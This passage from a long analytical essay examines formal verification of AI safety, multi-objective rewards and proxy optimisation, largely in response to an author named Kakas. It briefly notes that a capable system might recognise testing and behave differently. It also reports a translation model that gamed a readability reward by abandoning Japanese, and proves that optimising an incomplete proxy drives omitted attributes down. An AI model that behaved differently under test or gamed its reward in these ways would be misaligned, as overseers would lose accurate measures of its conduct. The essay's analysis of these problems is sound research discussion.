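and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from a known series of zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of this function has a real part of exactly ½. This limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from the best estimate of it.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also found no errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

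These checks give extremely strong assurance that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but they can't show that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The communities relied on experts who had examined the statement in Lean's standard library to establish that, and then used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. So even here one step depends on human judgement, although that judgement is very secure.

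Aristotle also wanted a demonstration to provide understanding, and the proof so far falls short of that. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and does not prove them. As a way of certifying its conclusion, the proof is one of the best demonstrations anyone has produced, but mathematicians still have a lot of work to do to explain the conclusion.

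Claude, which helped to find the proof, has no such certificate. As Torres relates, Alpöge spent months guiding it through repeated attempts. Like other language models, Claude can make mistakes, and the proof doesn't guarantee that its next answer will be right. This did not matter for the theorem, because Lean rejects an invalid step whoever suggests it. The Logic Theorist also separated proposing steps from checking them, on a tiny scale, and so does Turing's fallible machine if someone checks its answers. Developers can therefore pursue certainty in mathematics without a demonstrative science of intelligence or an infallible machine.

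### Proofs about what a machine will do

Some researchers want guarantees for the machine as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful systems should provide something like a proof of safety. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
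- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

They argue that testing can't give the same assurance. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

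This is the clearest modern form of the ambition to establish knowledge by proof. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof covers only the model. Engineers used formal methods to check software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof showed that the program was free of certain internal faults, but it couldn't show that the craft would land, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for some 20 per cent of the risk. If perfect software removed only that share, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs, adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model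 matches the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and give three replies. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

This is a sensible way to report a guarantee, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000, even though the proof has no gaps. The value of *ε* also needs a justification from outside the proof.

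Their second reply is that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window, while the person who guarantees the house has to know about all of them. The AI's model might also be impossible for humans to read or check.

The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and probably the best reason for building formal models. But it also means that the guarantee is conditional on those assumptions, which was Dickson's main point.

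The approach has more promise where designers control most of the relevant world. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones. For example, he wants proofs that a computer won't leak its secret keys. Another participant answered that a proof about a program's own behaviour is much easier than a proof that it won't harm anything else. Harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's database, and nobody can write a specification that covers every fault in every other machine.

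Funding has been moving towards the easier kind of proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas. Its director, Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that it had moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to rest on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight projects, worth £22 million in all, that will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct.

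### Idealisation and air resistance

A world model is an idealisation, so the dispute between Dickson and Dalrymple is partly about how much harm simplification does. When Kakas says that classical science selects dominant criteria by idealising its problems, he cites "Galilean Idealization" (1985) by the philosopher Ernan McMullin. McMullin is less critical of idealisation than this citation suggests. Galileo removed complications such as air resistance to find the simple law of falling bodies, and he knew that anyone applying the law would have to allow for them. McMullin treats restoring such complications as part of the method. If a model gets more accurate as scientists add back what they left out, they have good reason to think that the original model was broadly correct.

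Falling bodies show how this works. The schoolbook formula √(2*h*/*g*) gives 2.02 seconds for a height *h* of 20 metres. Now assume that air resistance grows with the square of the speed. The object then approaches a top speed *v*, at which the resistance balances its weight, and the time becomes

*t* = (*v*/*g*) arcosh(e^(*gh*/*v*²)).

Here arcosh is a standard function on scientific calculators. For a hammer with a top speed of about 60 metres per second, the second formula gives 2.04 seconds, so leaving out the air made little difference. For a table-tennis ball with a top speed of about 9 metres per second, it gives 2.9 seconds, and the simple formula is badly wrong. The simple formula is the limit of the second as *v* gets larger, so comparing the two shows when the simple one is safe to use.

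The fuller model also solves much of Kakas's harder problem, which he thought would have discouraged even Newton. The table-tennis ball lands at just under 9 metres per second, compared with nearly 20 without air, so about four-fifths of its energy has gone into the air, where it ends up as heat. With air resistance included, a student can calculate both the time and the heat, but not how much heat is acceptable.

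### Idealisations that stay

Restoring the missing factors isn't always possible. In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright discusses Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown across a square in Vienna. No physicist can calculate where it will land. Most would say that the laws of mechanics still govern the note and that the calculation is too hard. Cartwright sees no good reason to believe that the laws govern it, because the evidence for them comes from situations that fit the models.

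Cartwright had already argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that fundamental laws are strictly true only of objects in models. For example, the law of gravity gives the force between two bodies in terms of their masses and distance apart. If the bodies also carry electric charge, the force that moves them is different. A physicist will answer that the law describes only the part of the force due to gravity, but Cartwright doubts that such parts exist separately in nature.

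The difficulty of predicting where a banknote will land in the wind supports Kakas's claim that the laws of physics are exact only in an idealised world, but it doesn't show that another method would do better. Well-informed people couldn't predict where the banknote will land by debating it either. Engineers who need to know where something will land usually choose a heavier object or keep out the wind.

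In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), the philosopher Angela Potochnik goes further in defence of simplification, arguing that scientists often don't intend to remove their idealisations and are right not to. The causes are too tangled for people to grasp all at once, so scientists ignore most of them to make one pattern visible. For instance, biologists studying natural selection often assume an infinitely large population. Such a population is impossible, but the assumption removes the effects of chance and lets them see what selection does.

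The same model would be a poor guide for someone managing a herd of 20 antelopes. Each animal carries two copies of every gene, so the herd has 40. If one of these is a rare variant, and each of the 40 copies in the next generation of 20 animals is in effect drawn at random from the present ones, the chance that nobody inherits the variant is (39/40)^40, or about 36 per cent. The manager's model has to include chance, although the biologist studying selection was right to leave it out.

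It is a mistake to act on a simplified result without checking whether the missing factor matters to the decision. Simplifying is not itself a mistake, even if the factor is left out for good. A scientist who wants to understand a pattern may never need to restore the missing factor, but someone who acts on the result often does.

Kakas's argument still has some force after this correction, because a missing criterion is harder to notice than a missing cause. If a model leaves out a cause that matters, its predictions will eventually be wrong, and ordinary science has a good way of finding out why. If designers leave out a criterion, every prediction may be right and every test may succeed, because nobody has tested for it. People then notice the omission only when somebody objects or the harm gets large enough to see.

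### What AI developers simplify

The logic-based researchers simplified the world by pretending that only the actions on their list could happen. Developers of language models simplify the world much less. They train their models on vast amounts of text that people wrote for all sorts of purposes, and no one has to decide in advance which facts about guns or chairs are relevant. But they do simplify the measure of success, which is a single number to optimize during training and often a set of benchmark scores afterwards.

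A benchmark score is a proxy for how well a system will do in use. Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach. If nearly all the cows in the training and test pictures stand on grass, a program can get a high score by partly relying on the grass. As with air resistance, the missing factor shows up as wrong answers, and once somebody notices it, developers can easily fix the problem by adding pictures of cows on beaches.

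Other omissions are harder to repair. Biderman and colleagues describe how DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for making pictures from written descriptions, drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. The pictures became more varied, but the model kept the same bias. A physicist who restores air resistance adds it to the equation of motion, so it affects every result calculated from that equation. OpenAI changed the requests and left the finished model as it was, so the correction worked only for requests that the added words happened to suit.

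That is a good example of Kakas's complaint that developers treat ethical criteria as an afterthought. The developers trained the model for one purpose and noticed another criterion too late, which can happen in any kind of engineering. This doesn't show that they were following classical science, because OpenAI had no theory of the model to derive anything from.

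## Does a perfect or superhuman system need one dominant criterion?

Kakas holds that the pursuit of perfection requires "some dominant criterion". He argues that absolute rationality, his term for always choosing the option with the highest utility, forces designers to treat some criteria as strictly dominant. The claim is partly mathematical, so a small numerical example can test it.

### Three designs and several ways to choose

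Suppose a hospital has to choose among three versions of a diagnostic program. A panel has scored each version out of 100 for performance, understandability and ethics, which roughly correspond to Kakas's efficacy, cognicacy and ethicacy.

| Version | Performance | Understandability | Ethics | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 50 | 61.7 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 66 | 67.3 | 66 |
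| C | 60 | 90 | 80 | 76.7 | 60 |

One option *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The term comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto and has nothing to do with a dominant criterion, which is one that takes precedence over all the others. None of the three versions Pareto-dominates another, so the hospital needs some further rule. Three common rules give three different answers:

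- *Strict priority* ranks the options by the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break an exact tie. If performance comes first, the hospital picks A.
- A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, the hospital picks C.
- *Thresholds* exclude any option that falls below a set minimum. With a minimum of 65 on each criterion, only B is left.

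Only strict priority uses a dominant criterion. But the weighted sum is more one-sided than it looks, because it never picks B, whatever the weights. Suppose the hospital uses A for 40 per cent of its patients and C for the other 60 per cent. Average performance on one criterion is then 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74, and the averages on the other two are 70 and 68. This mixture beats B on all three criteria, so its weighted sum is higher whatever the weights. The mixture's sum lies between those of A and C, so at least one of them must also beat B.

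Suppose the hospital gives performance a weight of *p* and splits the rest equally between the other two criteria. C wins when *p* is below about 53 per cent, and A wins when it is above that. A developer who slowly raises *p* in search of a compromise will see the choice jump from C to A without stopping at B. This counts in Kakas's favour, since a method that gives no criterion priority can still fail to select the balanced design.

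The proof assumes that only averages matter. But under the mixture, no patient gets a balanced program, and 40 per cent get one that scores 40 for understandability. If the hospital wants every patient to have a reasonably understandable program, the mixture cannot replace B.

A single number can express that wish. If the hospital ranks the versions by their lowest scores, B wins with 66, against 60 for C and 40 for A. A designer who maximises the lowest score can raise it only by improving whatever is currently worst, so maximising a scalar objective doesn't have to destroy the balance.

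This rule does need a common scale. Suppose a more generous panel marks performance at ten times the square root of the old score, so that 60 becomes 77 and 70 becomes 84. The order on performance stays the same, but C's lowest score is now 77, and C beats B. Strict priority still picks A, and the thresholds still pick B if the panel converts the minimum for performance in the same way. (If the panel could only rank the versions on each criterion, without scoring them, Arrow's impossibility theorem would restrict the hospital's options further.) Since Kakas gives no scale for understandability or ethics, thresholds probably suit him best. But small changes in the thresholds can change the result. With a minimum of 60, both B and C pass, and with a minimum of 67, no version does.

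Suppose the developers build a fourth version, D, which scores (96, 92, 85). It Pareto-dominates the other three. D ranks first under strict priority, the lowest-score rule, equal weights and any other set of positive weights. It also passes every threshold that A, B or C could pass. The hospital gets the best available program on every criterion without deciding which criterion matters most.

### Rational choice and strict priority

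Kakas's remark about absolute rationality concerns the standard theory of rational choice, which rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. The theorem is about preferences among gambles, where a gamble gives each possible outcome some probability. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
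- *Independence*: a person who prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each of them, at the same odds, with some third option Z.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble that gives outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* otherwise, this is

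*p* × *u*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*y*).

The numbers are fixed once somebody chooses a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

Suppose the hospital's director likes B best and A least, so we set *u*(B) = 1 and *u*(A) = 0. If the director finds C for certain exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of B and a 20 per cent chance of A, then *u*(C) is 0.8. The director judged whole programs and could have weighed the three criteria in any way. For example, a program's utility could be the lowest of its three scores. So the theorem puts all outcomes on one scale, but it doesn't require one criterion to dominate.

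Strict priority violates the continuity axiom. Suppose programs X, Y and Z score (95, 50), (95, 40) and (60, 40) for performance and understandability, and average performance comes first. Then X beats Y on understandability, and Y beats Z on performance. Continuity requires some gamble between X and Z to be exactly as good as Y, but none is. Any chance of Z, however small, pulls average performance below 95, which makes the gamble worse than Y. With no chance of Z, the gamble is simply X, which is better than Y.

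This is nearly the reverse of Kakas's claim. The standard theory forbids designers from making some criteria strictly dominant whenever the lower criteria still count for something. It allows, but doesn't require, a designer to care only about performance. Such a designer is indifferent between X and Y, so the problem never arises.

Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) mentions. But the axiom is hard to give up in practice. A railway that gave safety strict priority could not accept the slightest extra risk to run faster or save money, and would probably run no trains. Kakas allows safety to dominate in critical systems, which is more sensibly read as a threshold for acceptable risk than as strict priority.

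Completeness is a better axiom for Kakas to reject. He wants a form of reasoning that can stay in a dilemma between several solutions, each appropriate for different reasons. This is different from indifference. Suppose the director cannot choose between B and C, and the developers then raise B's performance from 70 to 71. An indifferent director would now prefer B. If the director still cannot choose, then B and C were never equally good, and no pair of numbers describes the director's attitude to them.

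According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people hold that rationality doesn't require completeness. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that it be possible to fill the gaps in someone's preferences without breaking the other requirements. A program that has to act will in effect fill a gap by doing one thing or the other, unless its designers have it hand such cases to a person.

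### Is reward enough?

AI developers often specify a goal through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the method, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup argued that maximising reward could also account for intelligence itself. In one of their examples, a machine gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To score highly, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company.

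The pebble collector has one clearly dominant criterion, but the example is meant to show that a single simple reward would be enough for general intelligence. Kakas's argument requires a dominant criterion to be necessary, which Silver and his co-authors didn't claim. They wrote that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives".

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted combinations are too limited. As with B, if the frontier of best available trade-offs has a hollow, no weights will select the options inside it. They add that no single number can represent a strict priority, which is true when scores can take any value in a range. A utility function that did so would need to leave a gap, at each level of performance, between the values it gives the least and the most understandable program. The gaps couldn't overlap,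 and each would contain at least one fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as real numbers. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than fractions.

The difficulty disappears when the list of options is short. A lemma in *VSPO* (2026) gives the weight at which a weighted sum starts to pick the same option as strict priority. For A, B and C, performance must weigh more than 2.29 times as much as each of the other two criteria. If a program that scores (94.9, 100, 100) is added, performance must weigh more than 1,100 times as much as each of the others for the sum to pick A. The closer the options are in performance, the larger the weight has to be, and with a continuous range of options no weight is large enough.

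Vamplew and colleagues also make a weaker argument from biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize scalar reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, but they accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number. They also accept that designers can allow for changing weights by counting the animal's condition as part of the situation.

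A better argument for keeping the criteria separate is that people change their minds. If the hospital records only that C has a total of 230, nobody can work out how C would do under different weights. A program that has learned about each criterion separately can switch to new priorities almost at once, and its developers can explain a bad decision by pointing to the trade-off behind it. Vamplew and colleagues propose that developers compute the best policies for all possible utility functions, select one, review the results and select again if necessary. But this scheme also uses a utility function when developers select a policy. Much of the dispute is therefore about when designers should combine the criteria, and whether they can undo this later.

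### What a running total cannot express

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals satisfy the reward hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among gambles over histories, where a history is everything that the program observes and does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee that each history has a utility. But standard methods use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth axiom. Adding the same first step *t* to two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history that starts with *t* and goes on with *h* is then

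*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first step.

Suppose a robot cook should serve pasta today if it served soup yesterday, and soup if it served pasta. Which meal is better today depends on yesterday's meal, so the goal breaks the axiom, and no reward for today's meal alone can express it. The usual fix is to include yesterday's meal in the description of today's situation. A single reward can balance several criteria if the designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms. One of Bowling and colleagues' examples is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

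Thresholds can break the axioms if they apply to averages. Suppose the hospital wants the highest average performance, provided average understandability and average ethics are both at least 65. B meets this condition and A doesn't, so the hospital prefers B. If it instead uses C for half of its patients and A for the other half, the averages are (77.5, 65, 65). With C and B, they are (65, 78, 73). Both combinations meet the condition, and the one with A performs better, so the hospital prefers it. Mixing C into both options in the same proportion has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

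Hamidi and Deacon point out that the best policy for a goal of this kind may have to be random. Here the hospital does best by tossing a coin between A and C for each patient. Maximising an expected reward never requires a coin toss, because the average of two options can't be higher than the better one. But most people would think a hospital with this policy had misunderstood its own minimum standards. The problem disappears if the thresholds apply to each patient's program. The hospital can then give a program that fails a utility of zero, and any other program a utility equal to its performance score. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

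In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a more general result about goals that rank policies (complete rules for how to act) by their expected totals on several rewards. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies as such a goal does, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A Markov reward therefore can't express a strict priority of one reward over another, a threshold on a total, or the aim of raising the lowest total, apart from a few special cases.

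This is consistent with the finding that one number can pick B, because the lowest total is still one number. Skalse and Abate rule out rewarding it step by step. Suppose an assistant can earn a point for either accuracy or clarity at each step, and the goal is to make the lower of the two totals as high as possible. The right choice then depends on which total is behind, and a reward based on the latest step doesn't take that into account. Skalse and Abate also average the scores on each criterion before taking the lowest, rather than averaging the lowest scores. By their measure, the 40/60 mixture of A and C scores 68 and beats B.

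Skalse and Abate's result concerns the ranking of all policies. If designers care only about the best policy, there is usually a Markov reward under which it scores highest, for example one given whenever the program does what that policy would do. This is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the best policy. Skalse and Abate defend their stricter test, rightly it seems, by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the others correctly. They add that other algorithms can pursue many of these goals, for instance by training directly on a smooth formula that combines the expected totals.

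No way of writing down goals is perfect either. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 methods in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. A developer may therefore choose a weighted sum for convenience, even where a threshold would describe the goal better.

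### Training on several rewards

Developers of language models now routinely combine several rewards rather than choose a single criterion. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the need to balance objectives with no common measure as the default for general-purpose models. For example, the developers of Kimi k1.5 combined rewards for answers that a program can check, scores from models trained to judge answers, and a separately weighted reward for length. According to the same survey, however, one component of the combined reward can come to dominate training.

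One criterion can become dominant without anyone intending it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals are spread. Training then makes the answers with above-average totals more likely. Rewards that vary more between answers have more influence on this calculation. If two unrelated, equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98.

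In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Asked to translate a sentence about technology, it produced a simpler English sentence and scored 0.99 for readability.

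On the test set, that model's readability score rose from 0.67 before training to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Ichihara and colleagues then changed the method so that each reward had the same spread before the program added them. Readability was then 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, both slightly better than before training. When they asked another language model to compare each method's translations with those of the untrained model, it preferred the ordinary method's in 36 per cent of cases and the corrected method's in 69 per cent. A judge of this kind can make mistakes, but the difference is large, and output in English is clearly wrong.

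A fault in the arithmetic caused this, and the researchers fixed it while still maximising a single number. The case therefore only looks like a good example of what Kakas fears, in which one criterion takes over and another suffers.

Changing the weights doesn't always help. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. For example, a model that solves mathematics problems might get credit for a short answer only if the answer is correct. In their experiments, this improved the more important objective more than increasing its weight did. Giving correctness priority in this way corrects an imbalance, because the model would otherwise favour brevity over correctness.

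Liu and colleagues also noticed that GRPO loses information when it rescales the summed rewards. Suppose the model writes two answers and one earns no reward. The training signal is the same whether the other answer earns one reward or two, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. If the program rescales each reward separately, as in the repair to the translation experiment, an answer that earns both rewards gets twice the signal of an answer that earns one.

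Other researchers change the balance during training. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights at different stages, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts them towards rewards that the model has not yet learned to earn. *CorrGRPO* (2026) addresses the weaker signal that GRPO produces when rewards tend to rise and fall together. All three still combine several rewards into one training signal, but designers no longer have to choose a single fixed trade-off.

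A strict priority is surprisingly easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist with five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets on the whole list. So an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items gets 7. The paper calls the scheme lexicographic, or strictly prioritized, but it ranks these two ideas in the wrong order.

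*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a method that doesn't rank the objectives. It is designed to end at a point where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. This prevents waste but not imbalance. In the hospital example, A meets this description as well as B does, as long as D isn't available.

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained only for harmlessness scored highest on harmlessness but lost much of its helpfulness. A model trained for both was competitive with that model and with one trained only for helpfulness, so in that experiment a single model could have most of both qualities. Much of the research on balancing objectives uses models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the leading systems may behave differently.

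### Domination, combination and improvement

Kakas's premise runs together three claims about a perfect or superhuman system:

- One criterion dominates the others.
- All the criteria are combined on one scale.
- The system is better than its rivals in every respect.

The claim about combination is the most plausible of the three when "perfect" means optimal, because somebody has to rank the options unless one of them is best on every criterion. But the ranking can favour balance. If a hospital wants the lowest score to be as high as possible, B is the optimal choice, and no criterion is dominant.

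Kakas could reply that the combined scale is the dominant criterion. His premise would then be true by definition, but it would no longer support his conclusion that the balance will be lost, since the lowest-score scale is designed to protect that balance. The reply would also apply to his own dialectic scientist, because anyone who consistently prefers B to C and C to A is ranking them on some scale, even without writing down a number. Kakas can avoid this only by refusing to rank some of the options.

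Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is closer to the claim about being better in every respect, because it compares a system with people domain by domain. Developers could in principle meet that standard without giving any domain priority. Whether they can in practice depends on which designs exist, and D shows only that the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

Being better than people in every respect doesn't guarantee balance either. If human doctors scored (50, 35, 45) on the hospital's scale, all four programs, including the lopsided A, would beat them on every criterion. Bostrom's definition covers intellectual performance, so a superintelligence could outdo people at every intellectual task and still be less ethical or harder to understand than they are. Kakas is right to worry about such a system, though the definition doesn't require developers to build one.

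Every rule in the hospital example also depends on the panel's list of criteria. If the panel forgot to score privacy, even the lowest-score rule could pick a program that leaks patients' records.

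## What happens to the criteria that an optimiser leaves out?

A hospital that forgets to score a program on privacy may still get one that keeps patients' records safe, if its designers happened to take care of that. Kakas, however, expects harm, which he calls "pollution", to build up in whatever the designers neglect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions results on an omitted criterion must get worse, and that the harm can be unlimited. Real systems only sometimes meet those conditions.

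### A theorem about omitted attributes

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once all the resources are in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world little by little, within the available resources, until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, the machine keeps raising it.

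Each attribute also has a floor, below which it can't fall. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then go up, so the state would not be final.

A floor may be quite tolerable, so this isn't yet a disaster. The main theorem concerns how bad things can get. Choose any level of utility, however low. Every proxy that omits an attribute will eventually bring the person down to that level if two conditions hold:

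- Going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. (In mathematical terms, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, whatever utility one picks.)
- The floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The result holds whatever method the machine uses to raise the proxy. If the compactness condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that the machine can raise to its limit without ruining the person. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less utility, until spending more is no longer worthwhile.

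### A clinic that counts only scans

Suppose a clinic has ten staff hours a day to divide between scanning patients (*x*) and explaining the results to them (*y*), so that *x* + *y* ≤ 10. The value of the work to patients is

ln *x* + ln *y*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the hours on either task then adds the same amount, about 0.69. The clinic starts with one hour of each, while the other eight hours go unused. The manager sets up a scheduling program that counts only scanning hours.

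| Scanning (*x*) | Explaining (*y*) | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the program fills idle hours, and patients benefit. After that it can add scanning only by taking time from explanation. Between the second row and the fourth, scanning rises by 11 per cent and explanation falls by 99 per cent, to 36 seconds a day. Each further row lowers the value to patients by another 2.3, without limit. The program never comes near the best schedule, five hours of each, which is worth 3.22.

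A manager who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. One who surveyed patients during the first stage would also find them better off, and might conclude that scanning hours were a good measure of the clinic's work. Early success with a proxy is therefore weak evidence about what happens when somebody optimises it further.

More resources don't help much. With 20 staff hours, the program would end up with about 19.99 hours of scanning and 0.01 of explanation, for a value of −1.61. Doubling the hours adds about 0.69 to the value, but the program cancels that gain by halving the explanation time once more.

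### When the result fails

Small changes to the clinic prevent the disaster. If the law requires half an hour of explanation a day, the program stops at 9.5 and 0.5 hours, which is worth 1.56. Any legal minimum above about six minutes leaves patients better off than they were at the start. The second condition explains this result, and also why minimum standards are such a common way of controlling people who work to targets.

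The attributes may also be substitutes, so that an extra hour of scanning always makes up for a lost hour of explanation. The value would then be *x* + *y*, which would stay at 10 however the program divided the day. The compactness condition fails here, because the clinic could in principle keep trading one for the other forever without lowering the value.

The omitted attribute may also help to produce the one being optimised. Suppose patients who don't understand their results stop coming, so that the clinic can never do more than three hours of scanning per hour of explanation. The program now chooses 7.5 hours of scanning and 2.5 of explanation. That is worth 2.93, not far below the best possible, although explanation isn't part of the program's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this case out by assuming that every attribute always uses up resources.

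In their own example, the loss is limited. A video site's total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values may add up to at most 100. Say the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and its designers count only revenue and engagement. As the ranking program raises those two together, the total climbs to 20, when all four values are 5. It then drops to 14.1, somewhat below where it began, when diversity and well-being reach zero. It falls no further, because negative values also have positive squares, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would leave less room for revenue and engagement.

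So the theorem supports part of Kakas's argument and shows that he would have to assume the criteria compete, can't replace one another, and aren't protected by a minimum level. He would also have to assume that someone keeps optimising the same measure after doing so has stopped helping.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the machine can keep constant the attributes its proxy leaves out. The scheduling program would then use the eight idle hours, leave the single hour of explanation alone, and stop at 2.20. This approach is safe but unambitious. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is also hard to implement, because the designers have to make the machine avoid affecting many things that they haven't written down.

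Even so, this remedy can protect a criterion that nobody has thought of. A chemical company in 1930 that refused to release any new, long-lived gas in large quantities would have spared the ozone layer without knowing it was in danger. But the same rule would have kept many harmless gases off the market.

The other remedy is to update the proxy as conditions change. When the clinic reaches nine hours of scanning and one of explanation, a little more explanation is worth nine times as much as the same amount of scanning, so the manager should tell the program to count explanation instead. If the program moves one hour a day, the clinic reaches five hours of each after four days, and the manager can stop. A manager who looks again only after nine days will find ten hours of explanation and no scans. The guarantee depends on people reacting faster than the machine changes things.

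It also depends on a machine that doesn't destroy resources needlessly. If the machine might sacrifice any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. Repeated updating leads to the best possible state if the machine is efficient and also leaves the omitted attributes alone.

They conclude that incentives for AI systems must be "plastic", Kakas's word for criteria that give way to safety. But at each moment their machine is still maximising something. People provide the protection by monitoring the results and changing the objective, which is easier to combine with ordinary engineering than a new kind of science would be.

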